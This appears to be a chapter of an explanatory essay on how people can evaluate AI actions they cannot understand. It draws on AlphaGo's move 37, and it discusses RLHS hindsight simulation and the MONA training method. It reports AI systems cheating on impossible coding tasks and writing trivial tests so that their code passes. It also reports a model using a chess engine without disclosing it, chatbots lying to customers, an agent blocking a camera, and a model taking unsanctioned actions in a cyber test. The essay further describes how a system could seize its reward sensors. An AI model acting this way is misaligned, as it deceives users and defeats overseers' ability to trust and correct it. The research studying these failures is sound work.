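More data and more careful judges would help with all these difficulties, but they would help much less if the measured result isn't quite what the developer wanted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about training systems whose plans people can't follow, uses move 37 to explain why. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling strategy that keeps winning must be a good one. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy that earns a lot of it might be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that has reached unfamiliar situations where the reward is mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can be relied on to notice that they need to tell the two apart, let alone to do it.

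Discoveries and exploits both earn high rewards, so by Bayes' rule a high reward does little to distinguish them. The same was true of the verdicts of experts who thought every strange action looked wrong. Collecting more rewards of the same kind doesn't help. After 30,000 successes, an evaluator can be very sure that the strategy scores well without being any surer that it does what the developer wanted.

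How much this matters depends on the task. Winning is clear in chess and fairly clear in the video game StarCraft, although people may take it for granted that a program shouldn't issue commands faster than any human could. Success in a conversation or in general computer work is much harder to define. In longer tasks, an early action can also spoil a later measurement, such as when an agent writes easy tests for its own code.

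Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward, but first someone has to recognise the behaviour as bad. With outcome feedback, evaluators don't need to understand the action, but they still need to understand how its result could be faked.

Programming is a good place to look for faked results because researchers can set tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. For example, they can ask a model for a function that adds two numbers, but test that it returns 5 for 2 + 2. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used such tasks to measure how often models cheat. The leading models of the time cheated often, and the stronger ones generally cheated more.

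Cheating rates have since fallen, at least for Anthropic's models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares the share of impossible tasks on which that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.

| Task | Instructions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
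| Coding | No warning against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Warning against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | No warning against cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Warning against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, and warnings lowered its rate a good deal. Opus 4.6 unexpectedly cheated more on the computer tasks when its instructions warned against cheating, though this may be noise. Confirming a drop from 45% to 37.5% at the significance and power used above would take about 670 attempts by each model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The link *ImpossibleBench* found between model strength and cheating may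 therefore have weakened or reversed.

Giving a model an impossible task can reveal cheating only on that task, and most real tasks are possible. When a program passes the tests for a possible task, someone has to inspect it to tell whether the model cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) starts from the problem that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. It plants exploits in ordinary programming tasks so that a program can detect whether a model uses them. This measures how readily a model uses exploits that researchers have thought of, but an exploit that rests on a concept they lack is harder to plant.

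People can also disagree about what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's model Astra that a test would measure its ability to beat the best chess programs. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Anyone who saw only these scores would have thought Astra was a superb chess player. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In five more attempts, Astra did not use the engine, and it lost. The drop from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5 is large, although five attempts by themselves can't rule out a rate of engine use as high as 45%.

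An agent can also go beyond the limits of its test. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An evaluator who checked only whether the model had retrieved the data would have missed these actions.

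### Results or proposals

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much to rely on results when evaluating an AI system's actions. Some would let AI systems run experiments and have people judge the results, much as a manager judges an employee's work. Others would rather evaluate a proposed action before anyone carries it out.

The main argument for judging an AI system's actions by their results is that doing so allows better performance. The system may learn things about the consequences of its actions that its overseers don't know, so overseers who judge only its proposals will reject some of its best ideas, perhaps including its equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. A developer who accepts this lost performance may fall behind one who doesn't, and the loss could grow as systems learn more that people don't know.

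Those who prefer to judge proposals worry that a very capable system might get its highest reward by taking over the sensors that record the outcome, or the computers that calculate the reward. Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't help if the system already controls it. Code raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Running a program is usually the easiest way to find out whether it works, but reviewers who suspect that it contains an attack can't safely run it.

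Judging proposals risks deception as well as lost performance. If a system does much better when rewarded for results than when rewarded for convincing proposals, it probably knows things that its overseers don't, which also puts it in a better position to deceive them about a proposal.

Much of this disagreement is about when a system becomes able to interfere with its own evaluation. Before that point, developers can use results freely and correct the mistakes they find. Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that the dangers were still limited, and didn't recommend that developers give up outcome-based training for systems of that time. Unsanctioned actions like those of Claude Mythos 5 make that judgement harder to extend to current systems. Developers could test for the ability directly, and rely less on results as a system gets closer to it. But those tests would have to work on a system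 that may recognise them, and missing even one case could have serious consequences.

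## Waiting and judging with hindsight

Evaluators who can't judge an action when they first see it can wait. In hindsight evaluation, they give a verdict only after looking at what the action led to, or at a simulation of what it would lead to. This gives them more to base their opinion on, whereas a final score or a set of tests can replace it. People have had more than ten years to reconsider move 37, for example.

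### How opinion of move 37 settled

Some players came to approve of move 37 within hours. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, called it creative on the day of the game. He thought it justified move 15, which AlphaGo had played unusually early, and noted that the program ended up with 10 points of territory in the area. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that move 37 first looked like a beginner's move, because Lee could answer it by sealing off the whole right side. Lee instead defended further up the board and ended up two rows short of where his wall would have stood.

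A fuller analysis took six months. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, reports that Fan Hui reviewed all five games with the 9-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Their commentaries included AlphaGo's assessments during play. Fan also looked up when AlphaGo had found move 37. In a commentary quoted in *Learning to Play* (2026), he writes that the program hadn't been considering it a few turns earlier and found it only after Lee's move 36. So the people in DeepMind's London office who tried to work out AlphaGo's plan may have been looking for one that didn't exist.

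By April 2017, professionals were trying out some of AlphaGo's other ideas. One was an early corner invasion that textbooks had long discouraged because it gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, which reduced that influence. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) reports that at least one professional had already played this version in an official game. Players could test the idea themselves because corner patterns recur, whereas the exact position before move 37 came up only once.

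Stronger programs eventually rated Move 37 as good, though less exceptional than its fame suggests. KataGo's supporting analysis came three years and nine months after the game. KataGo's main developer has since commented on the forum post *What was so great about Move 37* that modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes around the move. Lee's reply was fine too, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Evaluators who called Move 37 a mistake in the first minutes were therefore wrong, and so was anyone who credited it with the win that evening.

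People still disagree about how much they learned from the move. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver describes the idea as "part of Go knowledge now". KataGo's developer thinks that if professionals have a better feeling for such moves today, it comes mostly from practising with programs, and that they probably couldn't explain why in words. If the developer is right, people can now judge the move reliably in hindsight but still haven't learned the concept behind it.

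### Why a quick verdict is easy to game

Unlike AlphaGo, chatbots are often rewarded for making a good first impression, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Raters usually choose before anyone has acted on the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters must therefore predict how acting on an answer would turn out, and that the answer itself can distort their prediction.

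They define two ways of valuing a conversation that ends at step k, after which the user acts for N more steps. The user's utility is

U = Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ), with t running from k to k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the user does, r is how much the user benefits, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later benefits count for less. Let EU(s, z) be the average utility of a user who starts in state s with state of mind z. Then

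Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The two values differ only in where s comes from. In the foresight value, s comes from b, the user's beliefs, which depend on z and therefore on whatever the chatbot has just told them. In the hindsight value, s comes from P, a world model's predictions of how things are and how they will turn out. Developers can keep the world model's internal state w independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Both formulas still contain z, because the user's state of mind determines what the user does next, such as which television to buy.

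Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop has one set, its listing doesn't give the resolution, and the chance that it is 8K is 20%. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a television 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer leaves and the value is 0. If it falsely promises 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys the set. The foresight value of the lie is

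0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

while its hindsight value is

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × (−1) = −0.60

Training on foresight would reward the lie, and training on hindsight would reward the honest answer.

The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it wrongly put the chance of 8K at 35%, the lie would still be worth −0.30. The chatbot can talk the customer into being 95% sure, but that doesn't change the world model's estimate. This is why Liang and colleagues think simulated outcomes can help even when they come from the AI's own world model.

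Under their argument, the chatbot has no incentive to distort a prediction, but it can still benefit from one that is already wrong. If the world model put the chance at 60%, the lie would be worth 0.20 and training would reward it. Likewise, if the world model consistently overrated one brand, the chatbot would learn to recommend it.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues turn this into a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), by adding a step before the rating. After the chatbot gives its advice, a simulated customer acts on it and a world model simulates the result. An evaluator then says which of two chatbots gave the better service.

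The researchers tested hindsight judging on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian food, and each conversation offered three options. Each option had a price and eight features, which its listing marked as present, absent or unspecified. The customer had one essential requirement and had to ask the chatbot, which could see the full listing. Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were the chatbots. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons per setting for training and kept 1,200 further examples for testing.

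They scored how well each customer really did:

- 0 for choosing nothing
- −1 for choosing an option that lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, and buying the $1,438 one would score 1, while buying the $1,860 one would score 0.77. A third set cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the third set had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

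As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

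No customer can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% bought something without the feature they needed. On average, they would have done better to buy nothing. The last row supports the argument about world models, because the small model simulated outcomes less accurately but still raised utility above zero. A utility of 0.18 is far from 1, although even perfect advice scores 0 when no option is suitable.

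The pattern also held with another training method, which learns from the comparisons directly instead of first training a separate reward model. Utility was −0.51 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after hindsight. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility. Some of the honesty also carried over to other tasks. When Llama-3-8B was trained only on shopping, its average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight but fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback.

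All these customers were simulated, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping tasks. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating.

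| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good on the first ratings alone. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well customers had done, but for the other chatbot they did. This suggests that quick ratings become more informative once a model stops misleading people.

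In a separate check on the simulated evaluator, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and its preference matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out disagreement in as many as a quarter of cases. The scenarios were also easy to judge in hindsight, because anyone can understand whether a television has 8K.

### Does it work with stronger models?

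The chatbots in these experiments were far weaker than today's. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up that shares some authors with the RLHS paper, found further evidence that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth. It used the same RLHF-trained Llama models, so it adds more support for the RLHS paper's account of the problem than for its proposed solution.

Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as AI does, because more capable models should predict consequences better. Research from 2026 gives this idea mixed support.

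*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that learns to propose AI research using predicted results in place of most real experiments. When the researchers ran some of the proposals, the predictor had ranked pairs of them correctly 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was accurate enough to guide training, but they had to keep updating the predictor with real results to limit how much it overestimated rewards. Simulated hindsight may also need updating with real results, since training changes which actions the world model has to predict.

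A simulation also has to give evaluators information they don't already have. *Augur* (2026) tested this on 50 product and policy decisions, which four AI models had to classify with and without simulated public reactions. The simulation didn't meet the standard set beforehand, which was to raise accuracy by at least 6 percentage points on average and, for most of the models, correct more errors than it introduced. It helped most when a decision's title gave the models little information, which is mildly encouraging for evaluators who lack a relevant concept.

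Another difficulty with simulated people is that a capable model may be bad at acting as if it didn't know something. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to play students with a particular misconception, then gave them feedback. A faithful simulation would change its answer more often when the feedback addressed that misconception than when it addressed another one. The models barely distinguished between the two kinds of feedback. They dropped the false belief and solved the problem again, and the models that corrected themselves most readily were the least faithful. A strong model playing an evaluator who lacks a concept might use the concept anyway. It might then approve of actions that would baffle a real evaluator, or see through advice that would fool one.

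None of these studies repeats the RLHS experiments on a stronger model. The original result may well hold there, but the evidence for that is indirect.

### What hindsight misses

Some harms stay hidden however long an evaluator waits. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The racks worked as promised, and the customer, who was also the evaluator, learned nothing about the other dishwashers and so had no reason to complain about overpaying by $180.

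The human study had the same problem, because participants who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable purchase, their second rating would not have reflected it. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that shows evaluators the full set of hindsight information, which aligned satisfaction and utility. This is easy to do with three dishwashers, but after move 37, an evaluator would have had to imagine a different game for each alternative to judge where it would have led.

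Evaluators may also see a result without being able to interpret it. The professionals in Seoul couldn't tell who was ahead midway through the second game, so showing them the board 50 moves after move 37 might have left them as unsure as before. Evaluators who can interpret a result may still reward the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight feedback encourages a system to produce whatever outcome will impress its overseer, and in one of their experiments, basing approval on outcomes brought reward hacking back.

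How long evaluators need to wait depends on how much the distant future matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of consequences, the remaining error in comparing two systems is at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference, where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 36% of the largest possible difference after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 1,000. If γ is 0.999, so that later consequences count for more, the limit is still 37% after 1,000 steps.

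A system may be obsolete before such a wait is over. DeepMind had moved on to AlphaGo Zero two years before KataGo's analysis of move 37 appeared. A verdict this late can't correct the system that acted or prevent what it did in the meantime, but it can still help developers train a successor if the successor makes similar choices for similar reasons.

Waiting is least useful when nobody can undo the action, as with surgery. The obvious answer is simulation, because evaluators can watch a simulated disaster without anyone being hurt. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes that people preview several possible futures before letting an AI agent act.

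If the action rests on a concept that people lack, though, perhaps only the AI can simulate the consequences well. AlphaGo could have shown the commentators in Seoul how it expected the game to go after move 37, and the preview would probably have looked good. A preview of move 79, its mistake in a game three days later, would probably have looked good too, because AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was still high.

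## Allowing only what the overseer can foresee

Evaluators who can't rely on results or simulations can use a stricter method called foresight approval. They reward an AI system only for actions that they expect to turn out well, before anyone sees the results. Researchers who favour this method argue that developers shouldn't train a very capable system towards strategies that its evaluator, or overseer, can't predict to be good. Such a system would gain nothing from an early action that corrupts a later score, but it would also gain nothing from finding a good move that its overseer can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

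### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay, which also appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an AI called Arthur that works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. An action therefore has to look good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would pass over a winning move if Hugh was sure to think it was bad.

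Christiano expected failures under this arrangement to be mild. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do lacklustre work, but it wouldn't pursue a mistaken goal against Hugh's wishes. If Arthur was smarter than Hugh expected, the main loss would be the excellent plans it couldn't use.

The research organisation Ought later promoted a similar idea called process-based supervision, in which people check the steps of a system's work instead of its final results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of an AI that advises a business on product launches and hiring. A process-based adviser would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who examines them with the help of AI tools, whereas an outcome-based adviser would learn from the company's returns.

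Checking every step isn't enough if training also passes credit for the final result back to earlier steps. The system can then learn steps that look good but set up an undeserved high score. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented a method that prevents this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Training optimizes only one step ahead, while the evaluator considers the future when approving each step. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had described the same idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), and one of the MONA team agreed that both versions went back to Christiano.

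### How MONA changes the objective

Suppose a system is in state sᵢ, takes action aᵢ and receives the reward r(sᵢ, aᵢ). Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], with j running from i + 1 to the last step

E is the average over the ways the task might continue, and γ again discounts later rewards. The second term lets a Go program learn a move whose benefit comes a hundred moves later, but it also lets a system learn to tamper with a measurement now and receive the reward afterwards.

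Myopic training drops that term and favours the action with the highest

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

This removes the reward for tampering, but it also removes most of the guidance. A Go program that gets its only reward at the end of the game would learn nothing about its opening moves. MONA therefore adds the evaluator's opinion:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Evaluators can spend as long as they like on this estimate, and can even commission a research project, but they must not look at what the action actually led to.

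Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each kind of training gives a system an incentive to control. A system has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. To find these incentives, they draw arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward used to train that action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later reward through every later state, so the system has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. With MONA, the action still affects the future, but later rewards don't count towards training that action, so the system only has an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

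Because approval is on that list, the system can still gain by making an action look better than it is. The theorem also describes incentives rather than behaviour. A system might take the first step of a harmful plan because that step looks good, and then happen to take the remaining steps too. It might also have learned long-term goals that its training never rewarded.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if approval equals each action's true long-term value under the best possible play. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from the resulting position, the system does at least as well as that expert. A Go program that looks only one step ahead could therefore still learn move 37 from perfect approval, but the professionals of 2016 couldn't have provided such approval. AlphaGo's value network might have come closer, but evaluators who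 used it would have been relying on predictions they couldn't make themselves.

### The spotlight

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the ground lit by a spotlight at night. Evaluators can tell good actions from bad ones inside the light but can only guess outside it, and AlphaGo showed that ordinary reinforcement learning will take a system outside. Many researchers try to widen the light by giving evaluators better tools. MONA instead stops rewarding the system for pursuing strategies that people can't evaluate.

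The system doesn't have to copy what people would do. It could work faster than any person, or invent a strategy and explain to its evaluators why it should work. But if an explanation can lead evaluators to approve an action, training will also favour persuasive explanations of bad actions.

The method assumes that people can judge a single action more easily than a long plan, because a single action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and is less likely to lead somewhere unfamiliar. It also assumes that cheating within one step usually does less harm than cheating across a long plan. Both assumptions depend on developers choosing small enough steps, and nobody knows how small those would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

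Move 37 is a difficult case for the first assumption because experts misjudged it even though it was a single action. Under MONA, that kind of mistake makes the system miss a good move. Evaluators who lack a concept may also make the more dangerous mistake of approving a bad action whose flaw only that concept would reveal.

### An AI that writes its own tests

In the most detailed experiment with MONA, an AI agent reads a programming problem in plain English, such as sorting a list of numbers, and writes ten tests for it. The agent then writes a program, and its main reward is the share of those tests that the program passes. Developers may need to rely on an AI to write the tests when a task is too vague for anyone to have written them in advance.

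An AI judge gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. It didn't check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The researchers measured the programs' actual quality with separate tests that weren't used in training.

The agent and the judge were both Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the program's later success.

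The MONA agents earned less measured reward than the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but they wrote better programs, as judged by the separate tests.

The transcripts show how this happened. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were making fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. One task was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested its program only on single words or empty text, while the MONA agent also used whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When the task was to sort a list, the MONA agent wrote a program that did so, but the ordinary agent's program returned whatever list it received. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order.

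A small calculation with invented scores shows why. Suppose the judge gives thorough and trivial tests the same 0.9, which counts a tenth as much as the program's score. The agent's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ignoring a small penalty for long programs, ordinary reinforcement learning compares

0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 for thorough tests

0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 for trivial tests

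and favours the trivial ones. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it compares 0.09 with 0.09 and favours neither.

MONA therefore didn't reward the agent for being thorough either. The MONA agent's better tests probably came partly from habits that Gemini already had, and a model with worse habits might have settled on easy tests because they are easier to get right. MONA also can't stop cheating within a single step. Some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, and only the penalty for long programs discouraged this.

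The researchers ran two other comparisons. In a loan-review task, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent whose decisions depended on applicants' nationality, which it was supposed to ignore, while the MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality. In a small grid game, an agent with a long planning horizon learned to block a camera so that it could push two boxes into a hole instead of one, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended.

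The team designed all three tasks to encourage cheating. *MONA three month later*, a 2025 update, reports that Gemini rarely tried to cheat in early versions of the programming task, and that both methods produced honest agents in those versions. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. To test whether MONA can correct existing cheating as well as prevent it, the team started the grid game with an agent that always cheated. MONA training replaced the cheating with the intended behaviour.

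### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection weakened when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored the agent's first step by the result after an unchanging copy of the model finished the job, instead of by the rater's opinion. The agent learned to steer the copy's decisions, and nationality affected them again, even though the agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead.

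Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for evaluators to decide what to approve. The most cautious evaluators approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so they suggest that evaluators will often do better to ask how useful the action would be if the AI carried on. Evaluators could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders who spotted a hidden trick might bet on a high score without telling anyone why. Simulating what the AI would do next is riskier still, and with a perfect simulator it creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. RLHS rates simulated outcomes, which makes its verdicts better informed but loses some of the protection that comes from approving only what the evaluator can foresee.

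The quality of the evaluator's foresight also matters. In the grid game, the researchers calculated perfect approval from a strategy that already solved the game as intended. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent solved the game less reliably, but it could still do well without cheating if training looked a suitable number of steps ahead.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The table compares the best of these runs with data the original team released.

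| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made it more competent, or taught it to cheat. The result does show how much the original success could depend on good approval. The researchers calculated that approval from a known solution, which evaluators who lack a concept can't do.

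### What critics expect to go wrong

When Farquhar and colleagues discussed MONA on an online forum, one commenter imagined using it to train an AI that operates a computer. Judges would rate every action without seeing its consequences, and the commenter worried that the AI would learn to take actions that impress the judges but achieve nothing.

Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, didn't expect this from a fairly weak system. If it were booking a restaurant table, an inattentive judge might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page. The judge would then see the mistake and approve going back, so the system would be inefficient but still useful. Shah would even let judges see the immediate effect of each click. This answer works for restaurant bookings because the judge recognises the mistake one step later, but a judge who lacks the relevant concept may not recognise it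 at all.

Another participant suggested having AI systems debate each step in front of a human judge, but conceded that a clever enough AI might still confuse the judge completely. Fooling someone about one step should still be harder than fooling them about the result of several weeks' work, so MONA looks better than outcome feedback on this point, though it isn't necessarily safe.

The same commenter asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked so well. The team replied that MONA will often get less measured reward, and that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers probably had no reason to use it yet. Another commenter wanted tests on tasks that hadn't been picked for being easy to cheat on. The team wanted them too, but had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work in more realistic settings and had moved on to other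 projects.

A further objection was that a benign superhuman AI would also enter unfamiliar states all the time, because its plans would go beyond anything people could conceive. If so, keeping a system inside the spotlight would rule out much of what makes it valuable. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system trained with MONA would struggle to find a move like AlphaGo's move 37, and might never find one, because such a move relies on looking ahead in ways that people don't expect. They think giving up such plans is probably worthwhile once systems are far more capable than humans.

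Byrnes is much more pessimistic about what an AI could accomplish under foresight approval. He agrees that it solves one real problem. If an AI sometimes gains a little money or influence in ways that nobody notices, outcome feedback may reward it for the benefits, and the AI may gradually become bolder. Foresight approval avoids this because the reward doesn't depend on those benefits. But Byrnes suspects that an advanced AI under this restriction might be unable to do anything significant.

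One reason is that the AI knows its project far better than an evaluator who sees only a single step. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. This might be the right question, but to reward it properly, the evaluator would have to distinguish it from perhaps a million similar questions that wouldn't help, which could mean redoing much of the design work.

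Another reason is that the AI can't easily get credit for finding out what it needs to know. Suppose it asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The evaluator can't tell whether it is unsure. So training favours requests for information the evaluator thinks the AI should need, which may differ from what it does need. An AI with a concept its evaluator lacks will probably have questions that make no sense to the evaluator.

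Byrnes returned to the problem in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). He imagines an AI that is trying to invent nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The evaluator can't rate this plan without knowing what the words mean. Byrnes still sees promise in approval-directed agents, partly because people sometimes behave well out of pride, guided by the imagined approval of someone they admire. But he says he has no plan for building an AI that works this way.

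His pessimism is partly a forecast about AI that learns in a more brain-like way, and he warns that it may not apply to language models. The MONA experiments can't show whether he is right, because people already knew what a good solution looked like in all three tasks. The experiments never required giving up an action like move 37, so they couldn't measure how much performance would be lost by doing so.

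### How sure should an evaluator be?

Christiano describes the choice evaluators face when an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and they can't understand the AI's argument. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they keep refusing in similar cases, they rule out a large range of things that AI could do.

A simple calculation shows when refusing is worth it. Let p be the probability that the unexplained action is good, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it isn't. If refusing leaves things as they are, allowing the action is better on average when

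p · G > (1 − p) · L

which is the same as

p > L / (G + L)

| Size of the loss | Probability of being good needed to allow the action |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | 20% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 9 times the gain | 90% |
| 99 times the gain | 99% |

In Go, a bad move loses about as much as a good one gains, so a judge who was 60% sure that move 37 was good should have let AlphaGo play it. Refusing would have given up an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the gain. If a failure lost 99 times what a success gained, the same judge should refuse, because allowing the action would lose an average of 0.4 × 99 − 0.6 = 39 times the gain. This difference in stakes explains why Farquhar and colleagues would reserve MONA for more powerful systems.

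A threshold of 99% is hard to reach without understanding the action. Starting from 60%, evaluators would need evidence that is 66 times as likely when the action is good as when it is bad. In the earlier invented example, a stronger, separately trained program was 7 times as likely to choose an action that was an insight as one that wasn't. Agreement from two such programs would multiply the odds by 49, which isn't quite enough. Adding a third would be enough, but only if the three programs didn't share the same mistakes.

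Manipulation can raise the bar further, because it may do much more harm than an honest error. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being an insight, a 30% chance of being an error that costs 1 and a 10% chance of being manipulation that costs 100. The average loss is

0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.3

so the gain from an insight would have to be more than 10.3 / 0.6 ≈ 17 to justify allowing the action. If manipulation cost no more than an error, a gain of 0.67 would be enough.

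Evaluators can apply this rule only to actions that a system proposes, and MONA affects which actions the system learns to propose. A system trained with MONA may never suggest its equivalent of move 37, even where a failure would do little harm. Developers could relax the restriction by letting training look several steps ahead. In the grid game, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. Developers could instead reduce L by trying unexplained actions only where the damage would be small and reversible.

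When the damage can't be limited, small errors in p matter a great deal. Suppose the loss from a failure is 99 times the gain from a success, and an evaluator is 99.5% sure that an action is good. Allowing it seems to bring an average benefit of half the gain. But if the true probability is 95%, allowing it brings an average loss of four times the gain.

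## Deferring to experts and to track records

Evaluators who can't tell how likely an unfamiliar action is to be good may be able to rely on someone else's judgement. Deference means accepting a verdict because of who or what gave it, without understanding the reasons. People often defer to doctors and mechanics, so deferring to AlphaGo about move 37 would have been quite ordinary. It is hard to decide whom to believe, though, when no human expert has the concept behind the action.

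### The case for deference

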